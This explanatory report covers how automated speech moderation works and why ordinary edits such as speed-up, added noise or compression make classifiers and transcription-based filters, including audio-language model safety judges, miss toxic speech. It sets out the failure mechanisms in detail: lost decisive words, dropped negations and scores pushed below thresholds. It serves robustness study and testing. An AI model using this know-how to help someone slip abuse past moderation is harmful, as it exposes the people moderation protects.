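# How ordinary audio edits cause automated speech moderation to miss toxic content

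## How software moderates speech

Automated speech moderation uses software to find abuse, sexual content, threats or scams in spoken audio. Game platforms run it on live voice chat, and other services on voice messages and the soundtracks of videos, because there is far more speech than people could listen to. Roblox, a platform of user-made games, handles millions of minutes of voice a day in 30 languages, according to its *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026).

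Speech moderation software misses some violations even in clean recordings, and ordinary changes to a recording can make it miss more. The software may stop flagging a clip that has been sped up, made noisier or heavily compressed, even if listeners can still understand it clearly. Where the error occurs depends on the steps between recording the audio and deciding whether to flag it.

### From recording to decision

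When a player records a voice message, the microphone turns the sound into a varying voltage, and the device samples that voltage, measuring it at regular intervals. Speech models commonly work at 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz), the rate Roblox specifies for the third version of its open voice safety classifier. At that rate, a six-second message becomes a list of 96,000 numbers. The list can represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, enough for most of what distinguishes one speech sound from another.

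Many systems then discard the stretches without speech. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) describes a voice activity detector, a small model that separates speech from silence and noise and runs before the main model. The detector reduced the audio to analyse by about 10% and helped most with noisy microphones. Long recordings also need to be cut into windows, each with its own set of scores. Roblox chose 15-second windows after finding that three quarters of the utterances in its voice chat were shorter than that. In *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (2024), Liu, Nandwana and colleagues kept the highest score in each category, so one high-scoring window is enough to flag a whole minute of audio.

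The next step converts the samples into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each short slice of time. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a common set of values for this step, used in a system that detects spoken attacks on voice assistants and builds on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Each slice, or frame, lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap by 15 milliseconds. At 16 kHz, a frame holds 400 samples. The software measures the energy in 80 frequency bands, which are narrower at low frequencies to roughly imitate human hearing, and takes the logarithm of each measurement. The six-second message becomes a grid about 600 columns wide and 80 rows high. Some models learn their own features from the raw samples instead.

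A neural network called an encoder turns the grid into a sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that summarise the sound around each moment. The sequence has to shrink to one vector before the system can score the clip as a whole. VoiceSHIELD takes the plain average:

h = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) / T

where e₁ to e_T are the vectors for successive moments. Ranjan and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since averaging favours what persists through an utterance over brief acoustic events. For toxicity the advantage is less obvious. A slur may last half a second, which is 25 of the 1,500 vectors the encoder produces for its standard 30-second input. The encoder does spread information between moments, so the slur is not diluted quite as badly as that ratio suggests.

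The model uses the single vector to compute a score between 0 and 1, often one for each category of violation. *Using toxic speech detection*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, shows the output for a player swearing about money spent on a game: 0.76 for overall toxicity, 0.99 for profanity, 0.66 for insult and 0.04 for hate speech. The operator sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags a clip. With a threshold of 0.6, this clip counts as both profanity and insult. With a threshold of 0.7, it no longer counts as an insult.

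Platforms respond to flagged speech in different ways. Roblox reports that it uses a second model to select the consequence, which starts with a warning and becomes more severe if the behaviour continues. In the *Call of Duty* games, according to Digital Trends, a system named ToxMod only passes suspected violations to people, who decide on bans.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a toxic clip that the software passes as acceptable, and a false alarm is a harmless clip that it flags. Raising the threshold increases misses and reduces false alarms. When Ranjan and colleagues raised theirs from 0.10 to 0.70, misses rose from 1.55% to 5.56% of malicious clips and false alarms fell from 0.45% of safe clips to none. (Their tables give different miss rates for the default threshold of 0.2, 2.33% in one and 2.00% in another.) These rates are very low, but they come from actors recorded in a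 studio. Even in those recordings, four of the seven missed clips in the main test had significant background noise.

Real voice chat is harder to moderate. Roblox reports that the third version of its classifier flags an average of 61% of toxic clips (its recall) at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Recall varies widely by language at that false-alarm rate, from 75.2% for Polish and 67.9% for English to 29.5% for Czech, according to Roblox's model card. The first version's recall in English was only 30.9%, according to Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025).

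A lower threshold would catch more toxic clips, but it would also flag more harmless speech, which is far more common. Roblox's internal system receives 10,000 requests a second at its peak. If nearly all of them are harmless, a 1% false-alarm rate means close to a hundred wrongly flagged clips every second. A platform that sends automatic warnings therefore has good reason to keep its threshold high, and many toxic clips will then score only slightly above it. Because the software already misses many toxic clips, a test can attribute a miss to an edit only if the software flagged the clip before the edit.

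### Transcript-based moderation

The oldest of the three main designs transcribes speech with automatic speech recognition (ASR) and gives the text to a classifier made for written messages. *Forgive or forget* (2026), a study of audio search, includes a simple version. The speech recogniser Silero transcribes each clip the search finds, the text classifier Detoxify scores the transcript, and the search engine removes any clips that Detoxify flags.

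The design can reuse years of work on text moderation, and a human reviewer can read the sentence that caused the flag. How much it catches depends first on the text classifier. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) reports that a word list applied to transcripts caught more than 80% of profanities but did poorly on hate speech and violent language, which people can express without any listed word. Transcription also takes time and computing power, and Roblox considered it prohibitively slow and expensive for all of its voice chat.

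The larger weakness is that the classifier never receives what the recogniser got wrong. The usual measure of that damage is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words spoken. If the recogniser transcribes "everyone knows you are scum" as "everyone knows you are some", one substitution in five words gives a WER of 20%, and the insult is lost. If it transcribes the sentence as "everyone knows you're scum", one substitution and one deletion give a WER of 40% (unless the scoring program expands contractions first), but the insult is intact. WER counts all words equally, even though some matter more than others for moderation.

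*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) measured how transcription errors affect moderation, using 24,000 synthetic spoken dialogues that each contain one unsafe turn. Two Whisper models transcribed the dialogues, and a text-only language model, Llama, rated the safety of each from 0 to 1. The study defined sensitivity as the average fall in that rating relative to safe dialogues, at whichever of five severity levels the fall was smallest. Sensitivity was 0.457 with correct transcripts but 0.282 with transcripts from the larger Whisper model, which had a word error rate (WER) of just 1.95% on the unsafe turns. Ivry and Watanabe attribute this loss of more than a third to the small number of words on which the verdict depends. The smaller Whisper model had a WER of 5.27% on the unsafe turns, more than twice as high, but sensitivity with its transcripts was no worse, at 0.288. A low average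 WER is therefore weak evidence that the words that determine the verdict were transcribed correctly.

### Direct speech classifiers

A direct speech classifier scores toxicity from the audio without producing a transcript. Its main advantage is speed: the smallest of three models Roblox described in 2024 needed 50 milliseconds for each second of audio. VoiceSHIELD is a partial compromise between direct classification and transcription. One encoder feeds both a transcriber and a small classifier, and the safety decision does not wait for the text.

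A model that classifies audio without a transcript can still depend on words through its training labels. Roblox had almost no labelled recordings when it started, so it built an automatic pipeline that transcribed voice chat, ran its existing text filter over the transcripts and used the results as training labels. The classifier thus learned to predict from sound how the text filter would classify the words. For the third version, Roblox added 29,000 hours labelled by people to 250,000 hours labelled by machine. The machine labels were based on transcripts, so they could capture little of what tone contributes to toxicity.

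Liu and colleagues, also at Roblox, improved a direct classifier by tying it more closely to the text. Their method, speech-text alignment, uses the transcript during training only. A text encoder turns the transcript into a vector that represents its meaning, and training pushes the speech model to produce a similar vector from the sound. The quantity that training tries to make small is

L = α · L_classifier + (1 − α) · L_text

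The first part of the training loss penalises wrong toxicity labels. The second penalises a mismatch between sound and text, and its better version requires each clip to lie closer to its own transcript than to the other transcripts in the same training batch. The best result came from setting α to 0.1, which puts nine tenths of the weight on matching the text, and applying the match at the last layer of the speech encoder. The gain was smaller at the first and middle layers.

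With alignment, average precision across four categories rose from 58.2 to 62.8. This measure summarises, from 0 to 100, how well the scores rank toxic clips above the rest. Racist speech gained most, from 66.3 to 77.3. Profanity scored about 95 with or without alignment, while bullying rose only from 37.2 to 40.8. Profanity scored higher than bullying partly because it filled most of the test hours, and common categories score higher by chance. But racist speech was rarer than bullying and still scored far better, which supports Liu and colleagues' explanation that some categories depend on recognisable keywords and others on the meaning of the whole sentence.

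Classifying speech directly from audio is not necessarily more accurate than transcribing it first. The direct classifier in MuTox performed on par with Whisper followed by Detoxify in the languages Detoxify covers. When Costa-jussà and colleagues trained the MuTox classifier on all 30 languages in their dataset, it did better on average with transcripts than with audio. The two designs seem to make mistakes on different clips, since the scores of the MuTox classifier and Detoxify correlated at only 0.46.

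### Audio-language models as judges

An audio-language model is a large language model that accepts sound as well as text. When it is used as a judge, it receives a clip and a written policy and returns a verdict or a safety score. An operator can change the policy by rewriting the instructions, without retraining the model, and can also give it the earlier turns of a conversation.

Giving a model the audio does not reliably improve detection. Ivry and Watanabe tested six audio-language models with audio, transcripts or both. Some did best with both, some did best with only one, and one detected almost nothing in any condition. In their main comparison, the highest sensitivity of any audio-language model was 0.280, against 0.457 for text-only Llama with correct transcripts. Rewording the instructions could shift sensitivity by as much as 0.4. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, also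 describe large audio-language models as costly to run and brittle when used as the only judge.

### Toxicity in the tone of voice

Transcripts do not capture some toxic speech. A polite sentence can be a threat when someone says it in a certain way, and sexual moaning contains no words. Transcript-based moderation cannot detect these cases, however good the recogniser is. The other two designs receive the necessary information, but whether they use it depends on their training.

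Most datasets are poorly suited to testing whether sound helps detect toxicity beyond what the words reveal. Annotators for MuTox heard 20,000 clips each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages, and noted whether toxicity lay in specific words, a raised voice, an aggressive tone or a veiled threat. But the researchers had used text classifiers on transcripts to select the likely toxic clips, which favours clips with toxic words. *ToxicTone* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) filtered its 52,062 Mandarin clips in much the same way, but still found a benefit from sound. A classifier working from transcripts reached an F1 score (a combined measure of recall and precision, the share of flags that are correct) of 57.5%, and adding acoustic and emotional features raised it to 64.2%. Emotional features alone reached only 48.0%, so an angry voice by itself is a poor indicator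 of toxicity.

*Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToxiAlert-Bench, a dataset of 32,561 English clips, about 61 hours, that labels the source of any toxicity. Of these clips, 6,953 are toxic through words only, 6,728 through tone only and 2,551 through both, while 16,329 are safe. The team's own direct classifier, ToxiAlert, separated toxic from safe clips with 86.3% accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio 64.5% and NetEase's commercial service Yidun 50.5%, about what a system would score by labelling every clip safe. Among clips toxic through tone alone, ToxiAlert chose the right category for 91.6% of sarcastic, 97.6% of frightening and 98.1% of sexual examples.

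These results show that a classifier can learn tone, but the comparison favours ToxiAlert because it was trained on the same dataset and the general models were not. Over a third of the clips are synthetic, made by having artificial voices chosen to sound toxic read harmless sentences, and a classifier may partly learn patterns specific to the voice generator. Not every platform would prohibit a sarcastic or frightening voice, either. On an older dataset that defines toxicity by words, ToxiAlert caught 80.9% of toxic clips with a balanced accuracy of 72.3%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on toxic and harmless clips, so ToxiAlert must have wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o Audio wrongly flagged about 10% and caught 48.5% of toxic clips. Sensitivity to tone may therefore cause many more false alarms.

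### Designs in use in 2025 and 2026

Roblox runs the clearest large example of a direct classifier. Other products mix designs. Amazon's service extracts acoustic features from each segment and text features from its transcript, then combines both with the context of the conversation, according to AWS's *Transcribe Toxicity Detection*. AWS's *Detecting toxic speech* notes that the service works on stored recordings in US English, not on live chat. AMD's *Real-Time Moderation with Ctrlvox* (2026) describes a smaller product that runs on the player's own computer and combines speech recognition, emotion features and a moderation language model.

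According to AWS, Modulate's ToxMod also combines speech recognition and language models with purpose-built audio models, and returns results within 40 seconds. *Call of Duty*, *Grand Theft Auto Online* and *Rainbow Six Siege* use it, according to Modulate (2026). *Hearing the Problem* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that after *Call of Duty* introduced ToxMod in 2023, the number of players exposed to severe toxic voice chat fell by about 50% in roughly two months, though the figure comes from the game's publisher and Modulate.

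It is harder to say how common moderation based only on transcripts remains. Modulate says that feeding transcripts to language models is the dominant approach to voice processing, though it sells an alternative. Audio-language models serve as judges mainly in safety filters around AI systems, and Kang and colleagues say existing filters often rely on them.

### Audible edits and inaudible ones

In this report, an edit is a change made to a recording by ordinary audio processing. An edit is imperceptible if listeners cannot tell the edited recording from the original, and intelligible if they can still make out the words. Most edits that matter here are noticeable but intelligible. For example, a voice message played moderately faster sounds plainly different from the original, but most people can still write down every word.

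Imperceptibility and intelligibility need different tests. To test whether an edit is imperceptible, a researcher plays listeners the original and edited audio and asks whether they notice a difference. To test whether the speech is still intelligible, the researcher asks listeners to write down what they heard and counts the errors. Word error rate (WER) can be used to score both people and software. Intelligibility matters more for moderation because an insult can hurt whenever the listener understands it. If the edit is audible, however, a human moderator could notice it.

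For added noise, the standard description is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the level of the speech relative to the noise in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise)

P is the average power of each sound. At 0 dB speech and noise have equal power, at 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has a tenth. Like WER, SNR is usually an average over a clip, so a recording with a high SNR can still have a burst of noise over the one word that made it toxic.

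Ordinary edits require no knowledge of the moderation model. This distinguishes them from noise calculated to fool a particular model, which Ranjan and colleagues describe as usually undetectable to people.

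## How an edit leads to a missed violation

An audio edit can cause a missed violation in two ways. In transcript-based moderation, the speech recogniser may drop or replace the word that made the message toxic, so the text classifier receives a harmless sentence. If a classifier works directly on the audio, the edited sound may be unlike anything in its training data, and the toxicity score may fall below the threshold.

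Commercial services are probably more exposed to the first problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, inferred from the services' responses that most of them transcribe the audio first.

### When the recogniser loses the decisive word

When speech is unclear, a recogniser tends to choose words that fit the remaining sound and the surrounding words, which can produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, give examples from requests to home assistants, mixed with the babble of other speakers. Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and "is it going to rain on monday" as "Is it going straight on Monday?" If a recogniser replaces an insult with an ordinary word in this way, nothing in the transcript used for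 moderation shows the substitution.

The recogniser can also leave the word out. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found that substitutions made up around 60% of one recogniser's errors and deletions just under 40%, while insertions were rare. The mix differs between recognisers. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared two with almost the same word error rate (WER), 8.3% and 8.2%. The first, a version of Whisper, had a deletion rate 0.9 percentage points higher and an insertion rate 1.1 points lower. A missing word is usually worse for moderation than an extra one, so moderation can miss more violations with one recogniser than with another that has the same WER.

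Many recognisers also give each word a confidence score, which could in principle warn that an insult has been lost from the transcript, but these scores are unreliable in noisy audio. According to *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025), some errors have low scores and are easy to reject, while others have misleadingly high scores.

Suppose a message contains one toxic word, and the text filter flags the message only if that word appears in the transcript. If the recogniser gets the word right 95% of the time before an edit and 80% of the time after it, the miss rate rises from 5% to 20%. A test that starts from seed clips, the unedited toxic clips that the software flags correctly, would give a lower miss rate of about 16% if the edit never restores a lost word. Of 100 such messages, 95 qualify as seed clips, and after the edit the software flags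 80 of those and misses 15.

Repeated toxic words change the result. Let p be the chance that the recogniser gets each word right, and suppose for now that errors on different words are independent. If any one of k toxic words is enough for a flag, the software misses the message only when the recogniser loses all of them:

miss rate = (1 − p)^k

Other violations depend on several ordinary words together. "I know where you live" may stop looking like a threat if the recogniser changes any of its main words. If the filter needs all k words, the miss rate is

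miss rate = 1 − p^k

| What the filter needs | Miss rate before the edit (p = 0.95) | Miss rate after the edit (p = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| One toxic word, spoken once | 5% | 20% |
| Either of two toxic words | 0.25% | 4% |
| Any of three toxic words | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| All of three words | 14% | 49% |

An automated moderation system is therefore much less likely to miss a stream of profanity than a threat in plain language, even when the recogniser transcribes every word equally well.

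Assuming that recognition errors are independent overstates how much repeating a toxic word reduces the chance of a missed violation. Errors often come in runs, as *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* observed, and an edit usually affects a whole clip. Suppose an edit leaves 80% of messages as clear as before, with each word recognised 95% of the time, but damages the other 20% so badly that each word is recognised only 20% of the time. The average recognition rate is still 80%, but the chance of missing both of two toxic words is 13%, compared with 4% if errors were independent.

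### When the score falls below the threshold

A direct classifier can miss a toxic clip without mistaking one word for another. Training teaches it to score toxic clips high and harmless clips low, but only for recordings like those in the training data. When an edit makes a clip sound unlike those recordings, training does little to constrain the score, which may fall, rise or stay the same.

Changes in a score are easier to compare as log-odds, an unbounded number that many classifiers compute first and then convert to a score between 0 and 1:

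log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

A toxic clip that scores 0.72 before an edit has log-odds of 0.94. If the edit lowers the log-odds by 1.0, to −0.06, the score falls to about 0.49, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 misses the clip. A clip that scores 0.95 starts with log-odds of 2.94. The same reduction brings them to 1.94, a score of about 0.87, so the system still flags it.

At this threshold, a log-odds loss of 1.0 causes the system to miss exactly those toxic clips that scored between 0.50 and 0.73. At a threshold of 0.7, the range is 0.70 to 0.86. The miss rate therefore depends on how many toxic clips scored just above the threshold, as well as on what the edit does to the sound, so the same loss can produce very different miss rates on two services. A real edit also lowers some scores more than others, so no single number describes its effect.

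Detectors of synthetic speech also compare a score with a threshold, and a threshold chosen for familiar audio can work badly on new audio. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) examined a detector with an equal error rate of 0.21% on familiar data. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. On an unfamiliar dataset, the equal error rate rose to 7.92%, but that figure assumes a new threshold chosen for that dataset. With the old threshold, the detector rejected 33.9% of genuine recordings, and its false-alarm and miss rates averaged 17.1%.

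Choosing a new threshold does not always solve the problem. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) used a detector threshold meant to wrongly flag only 1% of genuine speech. On newer data that included several compressed file formats, the detector wrongly flagged 20.23%, ranging from 18.5% to 25.3% depending on the format. A stricter threshold would have brought false alarms back to 1%, but the detector would then have caught only 1.46% of synthetic clips. The old and new datasets differ in more than file format, so compression alone may not explain the change. Both detectors also erred towards false alarms, whereas a moderation classifier whose scores moved the other way would miss violations.

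### Why average word error rate predicts misses poorly

Moderation accuracy depends more on which words the recogniser loses than on how many, as in Ivry and Watanabe's spoken dialogues. Ranjan and colleagues state that recognition errors, typically 8–12% of words in noisy speech, directly affect moderation accuracy, but the connection is looser than this suggests.

The clearest evidence comes from voice agents, programs that turn spoken requests into actions such as setting a thermostat. In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) took correct transcripts of 210 requests and made versions with a single error in different kinds of word. A language model then chose an action from each version. Because they compared versions of the same request with the same number of errors, WER could not explain any difference. An error in a function word, such as "a" for "the", reduced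 the share of correct actions by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 21.9 points for an error in a number and 25.7 for an error in a negation. Negation errors matter for abuse too, because if a recogniser drops "not" from "you do not deserve to live", the transcript states the opposite of what the speaker said.

A recogniser can also make many errors with little effect. *Not All Errors Are Equal*, by Kang, Li and colleagues (2024), used transcripts of people describing a picture to detect Alzheimer's disease. The recogniser's WER was 33.9%, yet the detector was right for 88% of the 48 people in the test, the same as with transcripts typed by hand. In the 40 cases where both kinds of transcript gave the same verdict, common words such as "the" and "and" accounted for 60% of the recognition errors, and words for things in the picture accounted for only 9%. Removing the words for things in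 the picture changed the detector's output more than removing other words did.

That result is less reassuring for moderation than it looks, because the recogniser was trained on other recordings of people describing the same picture, which contained the important words many times. A general recogniser's training data may contain few examples of a particular slur. The types of error also differed, although accuracy was equal. The automatic transcripts led to five false alarms and one miss, while the manual ones led to two false alarms and four misses.

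WER is still useful for comparing recognisers. In the voice-agent test, correct transcripts led to the right action for 82.3% of 594 requests. Three recognisers with WERs of 6.3%, 7.2% and 8.1% reached 74.9%, 73.2% and 71.9%, so accuracy fell as WER rose. *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a test of audio-language models in Persian, also found that models with lower WERs did better on tasks that depend mainly on words. But Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, found that language models tolerate some transcription errors and that different types of error affect them differently. A lower WER makes fewer misses likely, but to find out how many there will be, a tester has to run the edited clips through the whole system, or at least count errors on the toxic words.

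### What correct transcripts change

If transcription errors caused most of the mistakes in transcript-based moderation, correcting the transcripts should remove most of those mistakes. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,954 English and Spanish clips from MuTox. The researchers found errors in 21% of the automatic transcripts, corrected them by hand, and ran a word list and two neural classifiers on both the automatic and corrected versions.

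The corrections raised the classifiers' F1 scores only slightly. They barely changed the rate of false alarms on clips that mention a demographic group, the study's main subject. Bell and colleagues conclude that better classifiers would reduce this bias more than better transcription would.

The clips were unedited, and recognisers handle English and Spanish well. If an edit damaged many more transcripts, recognition errors would cause a larger share of the misses. Even so, the experiment shows that the text classifier still makes many mistakes when the transcript is accurate. Replacing the recogniser may help a developer catch violations that were missed because of an edit, but not those the system already missed without one.

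The annotators also disagreed about the correct answer for some clips. In the first round, the three annotators for each language were unanimous on whether the transcript was right in about 85% of clips, but on whether the clip was toxic in only 66%. After discussion, they still could not agree on the transcripts of seven clips. Some apparent misses in a test may therefore be clips on which people disagree.

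### Harmless words transcribed as offensive ones

Recognisers also put offensive words into harmless speech. In *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) collected about 7,000 videos from 24 popular YouTube channels for children and searched their Google and Amazon transcripts for 16 words that are unmistakably inappropriate for children. Nearly one video in ten had one of these words in at least one transcript, with far more in Amazon's than in Google's.

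Two annotators listened to 100 randomly chosen passages whose transcripts contained one of five such words, and found that none of the words had been spoken. One recogniser had transcribed "craft" as "crap", and another error turned "beach towel" into "bitch towel". Amazon's recogniser assigned high confidence to many of its mistakes. The likely causes Ramesh and colleagues noticed included background music, songs, baby talk, children's voices and non-native speakers.

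The researchers also tried to repair the errors by hiding the offensive word and having a language model choose a similar-looking replacement that fitted the sentence. The best model's first choice was right for about 25% of Amazon's errors and 28% of Google's. About one in six of its first choices was an offensive word. These recognisers date from 2022 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

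Background music can hide a real insult from the speech recogniser, but it can also cause the recogniser to mistake a harmless word for an insult. An edit may therefore increase both misses and false alarms, and a test of edited audio that uses only toxic clips will reveal only the misses. It may also undercount them, because if the recogniser misses the real insult but transcribes one that nobody said, the software still flags the clip and the test counts a success.

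### Hidden transcription in audio-language models

Audio-language models might seem to avoid the problem of lost words. Billa (2026) tested this in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*. A cascade here is a recogniser followed by a text-only language model. The hypothesis concerns tasks for which the transcript contains nearly everything relevant:

I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0

A is the audio, T is the transcript, and Y is the correct answer. The formula means that the audio adds almost no information about the answer once the transcript is known. Billa predicted that an audio-language model and a cascade would give the same answers on such tasks, including the same mistakes.

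A fair comparison requires both systems to reason equally well. For each of three open audio-language models, Billa therefore paired Whisper with that model's underlying language model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model, had no exact counterpart. Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

One model, Ultravox, came close to the prediction. Its agreement with the matching cascade, measured by kappa, was 0.93 for sorting news by topic, 0.78 for commonsense questions and 0.75 for judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. When both systems chose the wrong news topic, they chose the same wrong one 96% of the time. Most of those shared errors occurred despite a correct transcript, so they came from the language model's reasoning. In the positive-or-negative task, 66% of the shared errors involved a damaged transcript.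 Billa points out that dropping a single negation can reverse the judgment. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, agreed less with its cascade, with kappas from 0.54 to 0.85.

Billa also removed the parts of these two models' internal representations that predict text, which reduced accuracy to 0.3% or less on every task. Guessing would give 50% on a two-way choice, so the models must have stopped giving usable answers, and the intervention did more than hide a few words. The comparison of individual answers is better evidence that an audio-language model can lose a decisive word much as a recogniser does, with no transcript to show the loss.

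The cascades handled noise better than the audio-language models. With babble as loud as the speech (0 dB), Whisper followed by a Qwen language model lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. The audio-language models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on answering commonsense questions and classifying sentences as positive or negative. Gemini's accuracy on the sentence task fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, although it had beaten the cascade on clean speech.

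Choi and colleagues found nearly the opposite with a newer model family, Qwen2.5-Omni, after training its language component on home-assistant commands. At 0 dB, the larger version produced exactly the right command for 55.3% of recordings in the team's own dataset, compared with 44.8% for the cascade. It was also better at identifying the speaker's general intent. The advantage was less consistent for exact details, and in one example the smaller version turned a request for "rap" into one for "rock". Neither study tested toxicity, but the best design for recognising hostile intent might differ from the best one for recognising a particular slur.

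Both studies used Whisper large-v3 as the recogniser and babble from the same collection, but their cascades lost very different amounts of accuracy at 0 dB. Billa's Whisper cascades lost at most 4.2 points, while the larger cascade in the home-assistant test fell from 89.7% to 44.8%. The speech differed, since Billa used synthetic voices for these tasks. The tasks also differed, much as the repeated insult differed from the plain-language threat. A news item usually contains several words that reveal its topic, whereas a short command can fail if the recogniser misses one word.

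### Speech Robust Bench

A tester needs the same recordings under many controlled conditions to predict which edits will cause transcription errors. *Speech Robust Bench*, by Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), provides 114 conditions, including background noise, echo, changes of speed and pitch, filtering, and noise designed to mislead a recogniser. The benchmark also has recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties. Most of the artificial changes have four levels of severity, so a tester can see whether errors increase gradually or suddenly.

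The basic measure is the WER that a condition adds, called WER degradation (WERD):

WERD = WER(edited speech) − WER(clean speech)

If a recogniser has a WER of 8% on clean recordings and 20% on edited ones, its WERD is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the clean rate separates the effect of the edit from errors the recogniser would have made anyway.

Averages over many conditions need a further adjustment because errors on badly damaged speech are easier to excuse than errors on slightly altered speech. Shah and colleagues divide the added error by an estimate of how much the edit reduced sound quality. The estimate comes from two programs that predict listeners' ratings, and their predictions can differ sharply. On a scale with an average of 50, where higher means worse quality, one program scored the mildest speed increase at 21.7 and the other at 83.6. Sound quality also differs from intelligibility,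 so the adjusted scores do not measure how a recogniser compares with a human listener.

The recognisers in the benchmark date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are historical. The table gives results for four of them on English speech. Lower is better in every column. The second column of figures uses the quality-adjusted measure, so it can't be compared with the last two.

| Recogniser | WER on clean speech (%) | Added error, conditions without calculated noise (adjusted) | Added WER, noise calculated for each recording (points) | Added WER, one noise calculated for many recordings (points) |
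|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9 | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0 | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

Models that were more accurate on clean speech tended to be more robust, as did larger models, while the amount of training data had only a minor influence. But good performance on clean speech did not guarantee robustness. Canary led a public ranking of recognisers at the time but came fifth on the benchmark's ordinary conditions, and was particularly weak on echo and changes of speed and pitch.

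A model that handles ordinary edits well can still be vulnerable to calculated noise. Whisper large-v2 had the lowest added error on ordinary conditions, but noise calculated for each recording raised its word error rate by 53.6 points. Wav2Vec did poorly on ordinary conditions but lost the least to that kind of noise. However, a single noise pattern calculated to work on many recordings harmed Wav2Vec more than Whisper.

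## Changes of speed and timing

Faster playback is a standard feature of video and podcast players, and many people use it to save time. Software can change a recording's speed in two ways, which affect the voice differently.

### Resampling and time-stretching

Resampling changes speed and pitch together, as when a record turns too fast. It squeezes the same sound wave into less time, so each vibration becomes shorter and its frequency higher. Time-stretching changes the duration but keeps the pitch. (Despite the name, it can shorten speech as well as lengthen it.) For a speed factor r, where 1.5 means one and a half times normal speed, both edits give

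new duration = old duration / r

but only resampling also gives

new frequency = r × old frequency

At 1.5 times normal speed, a six-second message lasts four seconds with either method. Resampling also raises the pitch of a 120 Hz voice to 180 Hz, about seven semitones. The resonances of the mouth and throat, which distinguish one vowel from another, rise by the same factor. An edited file sampled at 16 kHz cannot contain frequencies above 8,000 Hz, so it loses everything above 5,333 Hz in the original, including much of the energy of an "s".

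Time-stretching software usually cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces and places them closer together or further apart. In Ghitza (2014), *Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations*, the software matched the pieces to the vibrations of the voice, which preserved both the pitch and the resonances. Valentini-Botinhao, Wester and colleagues (2019), in *Non linear time compression of clear and normal speech at high rates*, used a method that searches for the piece whose waveform best fits the one before it. Poorly matched joins can distort the sound, and the program used in the 2019 study comes with advice against compressing speech more than fourfold.

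A test result is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says which method produced the edited speech. Errors on time-stretched speech come from the changed timing and any distortion at the joins, while errors on resampled speech may also come from the change in pitch.

### What the model receives

A typical spectrogram has a new 25-millisecond frame every 10 milliseconds, whatever the speed of the speech. An 80-millisecond vowel fills eight frames at normal speed and about five at 1.5 times normal speed. At the faster speed, each frame covers 37.5 milliseconds of the original recording, so more of the speaker's mouth movements blur together in it.

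Speeding up audio affects short consonants first because they span the fewest frames. The burst of a "t" might last 30 milliseconds, long enough to contain a whole frame. At 1.5 times normal speed, the burst lasts 20 milliseconds, and every frame that includes it also includes some of the neighbouring sound. The vowel next to it is still long enough to fill several frames.

Word boundaries are easily lost for the same reason. The gap between two words is often very short or absent, so the recogniser has to detect the boundary from small changes in the sound. *Halving transcription time* (2025), a study of automatic transcripts of research interviews, found that when people spoke fast, the recogniser sometimes failed to identify words or separate them correctly, especially technical terms.

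Many encoders work in even coarser steps. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, a Facebook speech model that learns its own features from the raw samples, both produce one vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound. *AI-Guided Learning* (Kawamura, 2025) lists the steps by which wav2vec 2.0's seven layers shorten the input, and together they turn 320 samples into one vector. So an 80-millisecond vowel gets four vectors at normal speed and fewer than three at 1.5 times normal speed.

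Recognisers based on wav2vec 2.0 usually choose at most one character per vector, a method called connectionist temporal classification, so they can write no more than 50 characters per second of audio. The speaker recorded by Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues read at 215 words a minute. If a word averages four and a half letters and a space, that is about 20 characters a second, or 39 at double speed and 59 at triple speed. At triple speed, such a recogniser could not write out all of the speech, however well it was trained. Whisper generates text separately from the sequence of vectors, so it does not have this limit, but it also has less sound to work from when speech is sped up.

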